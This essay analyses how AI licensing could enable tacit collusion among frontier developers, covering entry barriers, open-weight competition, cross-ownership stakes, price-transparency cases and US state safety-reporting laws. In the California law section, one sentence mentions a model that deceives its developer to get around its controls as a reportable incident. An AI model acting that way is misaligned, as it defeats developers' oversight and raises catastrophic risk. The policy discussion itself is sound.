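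Slower releases could reduce ρ, the chance of displacement, whether a regulator imposed them or they followed from the industry's own calls to slow development. If developers respond to one another's prices every month, cutting the yearly chance of displacement from 25 per cent to 10 per cent lowers the threshold only from 0.51 to 0.50. With yearly contracts, the same change lowers it from 0.67 to 0.56. Slower releases would also give developers longer to settle on a common price before the next model disrupted it, which could matter more than either reduction in the threshold.

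Approval reviews could make tacit collusion harder to sustain if companies waited in turn for approval. Suppose that a regulator took six months to review each model and approved one developer's much earlier than its rival's. The first developer would have a protected lead for months instead of weeks. It could undercut its rival with little fear of retaliation until the second model was approved, and it might keep its customers afterwards.

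Under a ceiling on capability, developers could still make the permitted models cheaper to run. If one developer could process the same text at half the cost, the cost formula would apply just as it did before the ceiling, and the others might not know why its price had fallen. A regime that limited capability but let developers improve efficiency would therefore preserve more rivalry than one that also stopped them from changing their methods.

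The choice of licensees matters as well as the number. An authority that favoured companies with similar finances, products and safety departments could end up with four developers that found it easy to collude. It could instead give some weight to an applicant that had a lot of spare computing capacity or earned most of its money outside AI, provided it met the same safety conditions. The authority would then have to check at each renewal that the company was still different, because companies can change quickly, as Meta's approach to its models did within two years.

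## Entry barriers, unlicensed models and shared owners

An authority that chose licensees would also have to decide how easily other companies could join them. In an open market, a high collusive price attracts new sellers, who undercut the colluding firms and take the profit that made restraint worthwhile. The prospect of entry also weakens collusion before anyone enters, because firms that expect to lose that profit anyway have less to fear from retaliation if they cut prices.

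### How the chance of entry changes the threshold

Ivaldi and colleagues work out the second effect for two sellers, and the same steps apply to any number. Suppose that in each period there is a probability μ that a new firm enters, sells at cost for one period and leaves. In all other periods, n sellers split a profit of 100. In a period without entry, a seller that holds the price earns 100/n at once and expects (1 − μ) × 100/n in each later period. Undercutting brings in 100 once and nothing afterwards. The seller therefore holds the price if

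100/n + (100/n)(1 − μ) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 100.

Multiplying both sides by n(1 − δ)/100 and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ* = (n − 1) / (n − μ).

With two sellers, this is 1 / (2 − μ), the formula Ivaldi and colleagues published. With no chance of entry, it becomes 1 − 1/n, as before.

| Number of firms | δ* with no entry | δ* if μ = 0.25 | δ* if μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
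| 3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

When there is an even chance each period that a new firm will enter, two firms have the same threshold as three firms in a closed market, and three have the same threshold as five. A government that closed such a market to newcomers would need to license five firms to get the same protection against collusion that three gave before.

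As with breakthroughs, the relevant period is the time rivals take to respond, which makes the effect much smaller for AI developers. A 50 per cent chance of entry in a year is about a 6 per cent chance in a month. If three developers respond to one another monthly, their threshold rises only from 0.67 to 0.68. The formula understates the effect in one respect, because real entrants usually stay. If the first entrant held the price at cost permanently, the threshold would be (n − 1) / (n(1 − μ)), or 0.71 in this case, which patient developers would still meet easily. An entrant could also join the collusive pattern as one more member.

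Entry therefore protects customers mainly when a new seller arrives and takes business. A licensing requirement obstructs entry even if the number of licences isn't capped. If approval takes six months, the existing developers get a warning they wouldn't get if the newcomer could start selling within a week. They can keep their prices high until shortly before the newcomer is ready, then cut them and leave it with too little profit to stay.

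### How high the barriers already are

If hardly anyone can afford to enter, μ is already close to zero and requiring a licence reduces rivalry only slightly. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether entry into AI is already that expensive.

Vipra and Korinek (2023) made the case for high barriers in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. Training a model costs a lot but running it costs little, so the average cost falls as more people use it. One model can also do many jobs, from correcting code to planning holidays. Talent, data and computing power are scarce, and the first companies had already secured much of each.

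The two economists revised the paper a year later and described fierce competition instead. In September 2023, no other model matched OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

But Korinek and Vipra still had the original worry. They cited an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. Suppose customers pay developers a total of $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year. The market can then support six developers. If that cost triples each year while the $60 billion only doubles, the market can support four developers after one year and two after two years. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or revenues would grow faster.

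They also described a feedback loop in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one sooner, and so pulls further ahead. Anthropic now treats this loop as central to its business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic plans to have its models improve their successors and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. It puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Some of that computing will serve customers rather than train models, but few newcomers could sign contracts on that scale.

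Goldstein and Salib (2026), by contrast, argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training costs are modest compared with the market. They compare perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5's training run with about $5 billion a year to serve OpenAI's users and more than $13 billion in revenue. They also think that reaching the frontier late is much cheaper than reaching it first. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given ability halves every eight months, so a $1 billion model would cost about $125 million two years later. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train a model much more capable than GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge critics' objection that the DeepSeek figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model.

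User data could also protect the leading developers, as it does in online search, if a popular model improved further by learning from its users. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now improve their models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers, for which user data hardly matters.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, and Goldstein and Salib count only three or four companies at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib would accept unusually high profits for those companies as a reward for innovation, because followers would soon compete the profits away. That defence depends on followers being free to catch up, so it would fail under a licensing regime that held them back.

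A fixed licence threshold would also matter more each year. At first it would cover only models that almost nobody could afford to train. As the cost of reaching the threshold kept halving, more companies could afford it, and the licence would replace money as the main barrier to entry.

Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, gives an example of a secure incumbent holding back new technology. The telephone monopoly AT&T invented an answering machine and a speakerphone but kept them off the market because it feared they would harm its main business. In 1956, an antitrust settlement required it to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge, and other companies turned many of its inventions into products. Licensed AI developers with no outside challengers could similarly withhold a cheaper kind of model, and prices alone would not reveal that they had done so.

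### The incumbents' club

The day after Sam Altman called for AI licensing before Congress in 2023, the economist Joshua Gans warned that licences could turn a competitive market into an "incumbents' club". He also argues that a successful start-up could either go through the licensing process or sell itself to a company that already had a licence, and that selling would often look better. Gans compares this with biotechnology, where small firms develop drugs and large firms, which are used to dealing with the regulator, buy them.

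Suppose that a start-up's model would earn $100 million with a licence, that applying costs $20 million and that half of all applications fail. Staying independent is then worth $30 million on average, so an incumbent can remove a future rival by buying the company for little more than that. Without the licence requirement, the owners would have held out for close to $100 million.

Large companies have already absorbed AI start-ups without a formal merger. Korinek and Vipra report that in March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. A rule against licensees buying applicants would need to cover such deals too.

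Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, add that licences would give the leading companies more influence over policy. They also doubt that licences would keep others from getting dangerous models for more than a few years, since falling costs would eventually let too many groups train them. If so, the public would bear the harm of weaker competition in return for a temporary gain in safety.

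Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which issues American spectrum licences, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he writes that broadcast licences originally carried duties to promote competition and a diversity of voices. The industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed but kept its protection from newcomers. He calls Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea". He would keep the safety standards and the dedicated agency, apply them to every provider and drop the licence.

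The best reply to these critics is that Gans's preferred alternative, in which companies register and then pay for any harm they cause, works poorly for the disasters that advocates of licensing fear most. A start-up worth $50 million can lose no more than $50 million, whether its model causes $100 million of damage or $100 billion. Only a check before release can stop a company that could never pay for the consequences. Such a check also need not exclude many competitors if it applies only to the most powerful models. A $20 million review adds 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, and smaller companies can compete freely below the threshold.

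Delay is a harder objection to answer than expense. A six-month review could use up all of a newcomer's advantage in a market where the best model changes every few weeks. The reply is therefore convincing only if the regime has no cap on the number of licensees, a deadline for decisions, and a threshold that rises as older capabilities become cheap and familiar. Wheeler's experience suggests that licensees would lobby against all three.

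### Open-weight and foreign models

Companies without a licence could still limit the prices that licensed companies charge. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to it without paying to train it. This is the closest equivalent in AI to the sudden entry in Ivaldi and colleagues' model.

Suppose a customer values a task at $10 if the best licensed model does it and at $8 if an open-weight model does. Each model costs $2 per task to run. Many hosts offer the open-weight model at cost, which leaves the customer $6 better off. Licensed developers can then charge at most $4, even if they collude perfectly, because the customer would switch at any higher price. Their profit on each task is $2. If the open-weight model's work were worth only $5 to the customer, they could charge $7, and with no alternative at all they could charge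 the full $10.

Outside models therefore limit how much customers lose from collusion, but they don't make collusion harder to sustain. Two licensed developers can collude over $2 as easily as over $8. The limit also varies by task. An open-weight model may summarise an email as well as any other model, but it may be unable to solve a hard scientific problem, and customers with such problems would then have no protection.

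Goldstein and Salib put open-weight models roughly six months behind the frontier, but the article they cite for this dates from November 2024. OpenAI's price cut for Luna in July 2026 is better evidence that open-weight models restrain prices. The cut kept Luna, a small model, ahead of a Chinese open-weight model on quality for cost. The pressure was weaker at the top of OpenAI's range, where no open-weight model was as good.

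Open-weight models that trail by six months also discourage licensed developers from colluding to delay releases. If the developers all held back their next models for half a year, open-weight models would catch up with the ones already on sale.

This depends on what the licence covers. If it covers only training within the country, hosts can still offer foreign models of any strength. If it also covers distribution, as it would under the Sanders and Casar bill, hosts could not offer a model above the threshold without authorization. An open-weight developer might never qualify, because it cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. Unlicensed models would then improve only up to the threshold, while licensed models kept improving.

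Epoch AI estimates that progress is 14 points a year, so a six-month lag is a gap of 7 points. Two years after passing a fixed threshold, the leaders would be 28 points above it, about twice the distance between the first and fifth American developers in the summer of 2026.

Some people would use unlicensed models. Wheeler compares these models to pirate radio stations, one of which his agency traced to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. But hospitals, banks and government departments would not risk running an illegal model to save money, so unlicensed models would do little to hold down the prices these customers pay.

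The supply of open-weight models is also less secure than it looks. Developers publish them when it suits their business, and Meta already offers its best model only through its own service. Even Meta's earlier Llama licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which Korinek and Vipra say kept rival social networks from benefiting. Some followers also depend on the leaders. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca, an early open model that learned from the outputs of a closed one. Licensed developers could slow such followers by restricting access to their best systems.

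A government cannot fully resolve this problem. If models above the threshold are dangerous enough to need a licence, it can hardly let others distribute them without one to keep prices low. It can preserve competition from unlicensed models below the threshold and set the threshold no lower than safety requires. Above the threshold, customers would have to rely on competition among the licensees.

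### Fewer rivals than licences

The licensees may not be fully separate companies. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the partnerships included more than $20 billion of investment, and all three investors were also developing their own AI models. In return for their investment, they had obtained equity, shares of revenue and certain rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. A law firm, Troutman (2025), thought the report's influence was uncertain because the Trump administration seemed to be changing the FTC's priorities.

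The size of these stakes has since become clearer. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives Amazon's and Google's holdings from an amended version filed in November. The figures for Microsoft come from a newsletter, AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and are less certain.

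| Investor that also develops AI models | Developer | Stake | Other links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | about 27% | revenue share until 2030, rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7%, or 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares | cloud supplier |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% | cloud supplier |

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, as Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) also reports, and Anthropic's founders keep control. But a stake can weaken rivalry without votes, as with cross-ownership among the cellular operators, because the shareholder bears part of any loss it causes its rival. Google bears 13.7 per cent of any loss it causes Anthropic.

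In the quantity-setting example without collusion, each independent firm supplies one unit for every 1 of margin between price and cost. A firm that owns a share s of a rival supplies only 1 − s units for the same margin, because part of the harm from a lower price falls on its own investment. The price with n firms is therefore the same as if there were n − s independent firms. If Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic each had a licence, the stakes in the table would make them equivalent to about 4.4 independent firms. At a unit cost of 20, the price would be 38.4, compared with 36.7 if none of them owned a stake in another.

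The stakes also make collusion slightly easier. Suppose that Google and Anthropic were the only two sellers of an identical product. If Google undercut Anthropic, it would destroy profits in which it has a share, so it would accept a little less than half of the market to keep colluding. If Google had 46 per cent of the market and Anthropic 54 per cent, the threshold would fall from 0.50 to 0.46. Adding a third independent licensee would raise it to 0.65, so stakes of this size affect collusion far less than the number of firms does.

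If Microsoft could set OpenAI's prices, the two would count as one seller, even if they held separate licences. The rights of consultation and control that the FTC staff described therefore matter more to a licensing authority than the percentages.

Sharing revenue weakens rivalry further. Suppose OpenAI pays Microsoft 10 per cent of its revenue, an invented rate, and has a customer who pays $10 and costs $2 to serve. If Microsoft wins that customer at the same price and cost, it gains $8 but loses its $1 share of OpenAI's revenue and its 27 per cent share of the $7 that OpenAI would have kept. Its net gain is $5.11, which is 36 per cent less than an independent rival's.

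Some investors also hold stakes in both leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib cite a report that Amazon and Nvidia joined OpenAI's funding round of February 2026. In November, Nvidia and another chipmaker, AMD, were among seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Two years earlier, OpenAI had asked its investors, including Nvidia, not to fund its rivals. An investor in both companies would prefer them not to compete on price, but it can act on that preference only if managers listen.

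Suppliers can restrain rivalry more directly. A developer that cuts its prices needs extra computing capacity for the customers it wins, and a cloud company that sells a competing model could be slow to provide it. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use its position to strangle OpenAI. Long contracts reduce this danger for capacity a developer has already reserved, but not for the extra capacity it would need in a price war. Common suppliers also give developers similar costs, which makes it easier for them to collude.

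However, a supplier that sells no competing model usually gains when developers compete, because lower prices increase the use of models and therefore the demand for chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Such a company would lose sales if its customers colluded to build less. A supplier is most likely to benefit from restraint among developers if it competes with its own customers, as Google does with Anthropic.

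Goldstein and Salib object that new companies need to get money from somewhere, and successful technology companies are an obvious source. They add that Microsoft and OpenAI have been in conflict as often as they have cooperated. The calculation above partly supports them. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic reduced competition by the equivalent of 0.28 of a rival, but if Anthropic could not have reached the frontier without their money, customers gained a whole rival. A stake in a developer that could easily have raised the money elsewhere would bring no such gain.

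A licensing authority could allow such investments and still limit the harm. It could refuse to count two licensees as separate if one had any say over the other's prices or releases, and it could require cloud companies with their own models to reserve spare capacity for the developers they supply. Both measures would require the authority to read the companies' contracts, because a list of shareholders doesn't show who can delay a rival's data centre.

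## How market transparency helps or hinders collusion

Sellers can retaliate only against price cuts they notice. In most of the calculations so far, every seller learns of a rival's price cut, either at once or after a known delay. AI developers can see cuts to each other's list prices, but a developer can also give a large customer a private discount, and its rivals may see only that the customer has left.

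Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that the difficulty of detecting secret price cuts largely determines where collusion works. A seller that loses customers can't tell at first whether a rival has secretly undercut it or it has had bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the seller to a player who suspects that a die is loaded. If a player with a fair die would lose 30 per cent of rounds on average, bad luck alone would produce 20 or more losses in 50 rounds about 8 per cent of the time, 40 or more in 100 about 2 per cent of the time, and 400 or more in 1,000 almost never. A seller with only a few large customers has as little evidence as a player who has seen only a few rounds.

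Small customers are harder to win over with secret discounts because a seller has to offer so many. If rivals have a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each discount, a seller that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being found out. With 1,000 customers, discovery is almost certain. Stigler therefore expected collusion to hold against small buyers even where large ones got discounts. AI developers could secretly cut the price in a contract with a bank, but not the price of a consumer subscription.

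Stigler also calculated how many sales a seller could gain through secret discounts before its rivals became suspicious. He assumed that a rival suspects a price cut when it loses unusually many customers and one competitor gains unusually many of them. The next table uses his figures for a market with 100 equal customers, each with a 90 per cent chance of staying with its usual supplier. The last column gives the total gain from all rivals.

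| Number of sellers | Extra sales from each rival | Extra sales in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 4% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 12% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 17% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 22% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 49% |

Adding a third seller almost triples the sales that each can gain unnoticed. This effect doesn't depend on patience, so it could matter even among developers that easily meet the thresholds calculated earlier.

Governments are an exception, because they often publish the bids they receive. Stigler considered the public opening of sealed bids the ideal way to detect price cuts, and predicted that collusion would work best against buyers who report prices fully and correctly. A government that published each AI developer's bid would therefore help the developers police a common price.

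### Price wars that follow bad luck

Green and Porter formalized Stigler's problem in 1984. Ivaldi and colleagues present a simpler version by Jean Tirole. Two sellers of an identical product again share a profit of 100 each period, but each can see only its own price and sales. In each period, demand vanishes with probability q, and neither seller sells anything. A seller with no sales can't tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it.

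The sellers must respond to bad periods, because otherwise either one could undercut the other, take the whole 100 and leave its rival to blame weak demand. But ending collusion for good after one bad period would give up more profit than necessary. Their best strategy is to charge the high price until a seller has no sales, price at cost for T periods, and then return to the high price.

Let V be what this pattern is worth to each seller at the start of a period with the high price. If customers arrive, the seller earns 50 and carries on. If they don't, it earns nothing and has to wait until the price war is over. So

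V = (1 − q)(50 + δV) + q × δ^(T+1) × V.

If customers arrive, a seller that undercuts earns 100 instead of 50, but it also starts a price war. It then gets V only after T + 1 periods instead of in the next one. It holds the high price if

δV − δ^(T+1) × V ≥ 50.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the two conditions give the following results:

| Chance of a bad period | Shortest price war that deters undercutting | Value of collusion to each seller | Value if sellers could see each other's prices |
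|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 periods | 384 | 450 |
| 20% | 2 periods | 298 | 400 |
| 30% | 4 periods | 181 | 350 |
| 40% | 8 periods | 98 | 300 |
| 45% | no length is enough | 0 | 275 |

The last column falls only because customers stay away more often. The difference between the last two columns is the cost of the price wars. Hidden prices cost the sellers about 15 per cent of what collusion would otherwise be worth when one period in ten is bad, and two-thirds when four in ten are. No seller in this model cheats, so every price war punishes sellers that have done nothing wrong. The price wars are still necessary, because undercutting would be profitable without them.

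Even a permanent price war deters undercutting only if δ is at least 1 / (2(1 − q)). When q is 50 per cent or more, no seller is patient enough. The same steps for n sellers give

δ* = (n − 1) / (n(1 − q)),

so collusion becomes impossible once q reaches 1/n, which is 33 per cent with three sellers, 25 per cent with four and 20 per cent with five.

Firms cannot overcome this limit by being more patient. At an annual interest rate of 10 per cent, the basic formula implied that 126 firms could collude if they responded to one another monthly. If one month in ten is bad and sellers see only their own sales, the maximum falls to nine. If one month in five is bad, it falls to four.

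These limits are too strict for most real markets, where demand dips instead of vanishing and a seller can learn something from the size of its loss. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that what firms can infer matters, not only what they observe directly. In a stable market, a firm may be able to tell from its own sales that a rival has cheated. AI developers would find this harder, because they can lose customers to a rival's better model as quickly as to a secret discount.

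Secrecy hinders collusion much less when it only hides some price cuts than when it also causes price wars by mistake. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) gives a formula for the first case. It implies that n price-setting sellers of an identical product can sustain collusion if the interest rate per period is no more than the chance of detecting a price cut divided by n − 1. Patient sellers can therefore collude even if they miss most price cuts. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, two sellers need less than a 1 per cent chance of noticing a price cut each month, and five need about a 3 per cent chance.

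### Which information helps sellers

The effect of sharing information depends on whose conduct it covers, how soon it arrives, whether it concerns the past or the future, and who else can see it.

Colluding firms can use figures for individual firms to identify who has cheated, but an industry total shows them at most that someone has. In 1992 the European Commission objected to an exchange of sales figures among eight manufacturers and importers of tractors in Britain. It argued that detailed figures for each company would destroy the remaining hidden competition between them, though it did not allege that they had colluded on price. It accepted the use of industry totals.

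Industry totals hide little when there are few firms, because each firm can subtract its own figure from the total. With two firms, the remainder is the rival's exact sales. In cases about cartonboard and waste paper, the Commission wanted each total to combine figures from at least three or four firms. A regulator with only two or three licensed AI developers could not make their figures anonymous just by adding them up.

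Delay also makes information less useful to sellers, but the basic formula suggests that the delay would have to be very long to prevent collusion. The limit calculated earlier was about seven years for two sellers, and it is still a little over two years for five. Delay probably matters more when market conditions are changing. If a rival has since replaced an AI model, the model's price from six months ago is a poor guide to what the rival charges now.

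Sellers can use information about past conduct to enforce an understanding and information about future plans to reach one. Eight US airlines once shared fares through a jointly owned company, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. An airline could propose ending a discount by announcing a last ticket date for it. The discount ended if the others did the same, and otherwise the airline could postpone the date without losing a sale. Overgaard and Møllgaard describe how several rounds of such proposals raised the lowest fares by $20 each way on hundreds of routes. By one estimate, the increases were worth $7 million a month to a single airline. In a settlement with the US Department of Justice, the airlines agreed to stop using last ticket dates.

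An announcement that binds a seller is less useful for this kind of negotiation, because the seller loses customers if its rivals don't follow. Kai-Uwe Kühn therefore recommends banning private exchanges of future prices and production plans, but generally allowing public announcements that commit firms to their customers. Overgaard and Møllgaard adopt his recommendations. They would also treat exchanges of individual firms' past prices and quantities as highly suspect, and exchanges of aggregate data as mostly harmless.

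Public information reaches buyers as well as sellers, which has two opposite effects on collusion. If more customers notice a price cut, the seller that makes it gains more sales. But its rivals can win those customers back just as easily, so retaliation is also more severe. Overgaard and Møllgaard conclude that either effect can be larger. They add that with about two to five firms, collusion may be hardest when transparency is less than full. Competition would work best if buyers could compare every offer but sellers couldn't see one another's. They admit that this is hard to achieve, since a seller can usually see whatever its customers can.

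### Danish concrete

Denmark's competition authority published the prices that customers paid for ready-mixed concrete, expecting builders to use the figures to bargain. Manufacturers had public list prices but gave customers private discounts, typically of 25% or more. In October 1993 the authority decided to collect invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and publish them about once a quarter.

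Average prices rose by 19 per cent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by less than 2 per cent. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) looked most closely at four plants that served Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city. The plants had three owners, who together held nearly the whole local market.

The authority released the January prices on 8 April and the April prices on 5 July. Between April and July, prices at the four plants rose by 20 to 25 per cent. Before that, they had differed from the average by up to 30 per cent. By the end of the period they differed by only about 2 to 4 per cent, and the largest discounts had disappeared. The data were about three months old when they appeared, evidently recent enough to be useful.

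Higher costs cannot explain the jump, because wages and energy prices were flat and cement became cheaper. Demand was recovering from a recession, but the plants had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987, when the country produced over 50 per cent more concrete than in 1994, plants used only about 41 per cent of their production capacity.

The pattern across regions also fits collusion. Prices rose much less around Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

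The main weakness is that Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the authority did not publish them. The authority had some earlier figures but would not release them. Prices might have been unusually low at the start of 1994, just after the recession, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. But that would not easily explain why prices converged so closely. The authority decided in December 1996 to stop publishing the prices. By then it had concluded that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

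Albaek and colleagues also cite two American studies that found a similar result for rail freight, where rates rose after Congress required railways to disclose the terms of individual contracts.

### Compulsory disclosure of petrol prices

Studies of petrol stations often have the comparison data that were missing in Denmark. In 2012 Chile required stations to report prices to a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. The website started with Santiago's region in March and expanded in stages to the rest of the country by July, so researchers could compare cities where disclosure had begun with those where it had not.

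Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used data from six cities between 2010 and 2013 and found that disclosing petrol stations' prices increased their margins by 9 per cent on average. The effect depended on whether drivers used the information. Luco used the locations of people who searched for prices on a smartphone app to identify where drivers compared stations most. Margins rose least in those areas, which also had higher incomes, and fell in some of them. Margins rose most in poorer areas.

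Disclosure can lower prices when it mainly informs buyers. Italy put up motorway signs showing prices at nearby stations. Chicago Booth's *How to drive down gas prices* reports that petrol became about one euro cent a litre cheaper, or about 20 per cent of the stations' margins. Drivers on a motorway can't easily compare stations without such signs, but station managers could probably already find out their rivals' prices.

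Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026), in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*, reach a similar conclusion from Germany's disclosure rules. Disclosure helped competition more where buyers had known little beforehand, where there were many sellers, and where information campaigns encouraged drivers to use it. A market with a few licensed AI developers would not have many sellers. Its customers can also already see list prices, so a rule that disclosed discounts in large contracts would be closer to the Danish experiment than to the Italian signs.

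The effects of disclosure can also take a long time to appear. Luco cites research on Perth, Australia, where petrol stations had to report each day's prices to the authorities a day in advance. The stations took twelve years to learn to coordinate prices through this system, so a study of the first few years would have missed the effect.

A government can also choose which prices to show. Martin (2020), in *Market Transparency and Consumer Search*, used a model of the German petrol market to estimate what would happen if drivers saw only the cheapest offers. Drivers did best when they saw the cheapest 20 per cent. Stations competed to appear on the list, which cut drivers' spending by 1.2 per cent. Showing fewer offers than that made it harder for drivers to find a station that suited them.

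### When sellers do better knowing less

Members of some illegal cartels have hidden their individual figures from one another. In a European graphite cartel, members passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Three other cartels, including one in plasterboard, sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. All four were already breaking the law, so they probably didn't do this to satisfy antitrust authorities.

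Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain why it could help a cartel if its members hid their sales from one another. In many cartels, each member sells only in its home market. A member that knows a rival's recent sales can tell when the rival's market is booming and choose that moment to start selling there.

Suppose two firms each earn 150 from their own market in a good period and 50 in a bad one, and good and bad periods are equally likely. If a firm invades its rival's market, it takes that market's profit for one period, and then both markets become competitive and neither firm earns anything. If the firm can't tell whether its rival's market is in a good period, it expects to gain 100 by invading and to lose an average of 100 in every later period, so it stays out if its discount factor δ is at least 0.5. If it can tell, it waits for a good period and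 gains 150, so it stays out only if δ is at least 0.6.

This benefit of privacy is greatest when firms are only just patient enough to collude. Each firm must also be able to notice when another enters its home market, which is easier for a regional manufacturer than for an AI developer. The cartels in these examples could also meet and appoint an intermediary, whereas firms that collude tacitly have to rely on what they can observe.

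Sugaya and Wolitzky also show when the usual view is right. If firms choose quantities and demand is linear, as in the earlier example, no form of secrecy lets them earn more than full transparency does. The same is true of firms that set prices for different products and face linear demand. In these cases, firms collude best by keeping their behavior steady, so detailed information helps them detect cheating but doesn't help them choose a better time to cheat.

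Competition can also weaken when only one seller loses information. Five petrol chains in Melbourne subscribed to a private service that updated them on each station's prices every 15 to 30 minutes. Australia's competition authority suspected that this helped them collude, and in 2016 it got one chain, Coles, to leave the service. Il Sole 24 Ore's *High petrol prices aren't just down to the war* reports that margins then rose by 50 per cent.

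Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, argue that Coles was committed to its prices because it couldn't see rivals' prices quickly enough to react to them. A chain in that position can set a high price and let better-informed rivals follow, instead of joining a series of small cuts. This can happen without any threat of retaliation, so the higher margins are not necessarily a sign of tacit collusion. They do suggest that removing one company's access to shared data can work less well as a remedy than closing the exchange.

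In laboratory markets, detailed information about rivals can increase competition because sellers copy whoever earns the most. Huck, Normann and Oechssler found this in quantity-setting experiments where sellers could see each rival's output and profit. In the earlier quantity-setting example, a seller that supplies 37.5 units while its rival supplies 25 earns 1,406, and the rival earns 938. If the rival copies the larger output, total output rises and the price falls further.

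But imitation may not last. In the laboratory markets that ran for 1,200 periods, some pairs eventually switched from imitation to collusion.

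## What safety reports reveal to rivals

No AI safety law adopted by late 2026 makes developers disclose what individual customers pay, so none repeats Denmark's mistake of publishing private discounts. But some of these laws make developers disclose things they could otherwise hide from each other, such as how dangerous an unreleased model is. A developer could use that information to check whether its rivals were holding back as much as it was.

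### Reports in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk tests, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

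Other reports go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. About every three months, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including unreleased ones. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. From 2027 the office will send the legislature a yearly report that combines the incidents without naming the developers.

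Few events count as critical safety incidents, because most of the categories require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore have a serious security failure that it does not have to report.

New York's law follows the same pattern. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also tell the state who owns them. A private company must list everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more, which would include Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. For a publicly traded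 company the cutoff is 50 per cent, so Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic would not appear once Anthropic went public. A licensing authority looking for shared owners would have to find those stakes in securities filings.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require a yearly outside audit. Its law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and published frameworks start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents but lets developers forbid copying and note-taking. A developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the risk summaries in transparency reports must be machine-readable,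 so that outsiders can check a developer's claims more easily. Rivals could use the same files to compare developers automatically.

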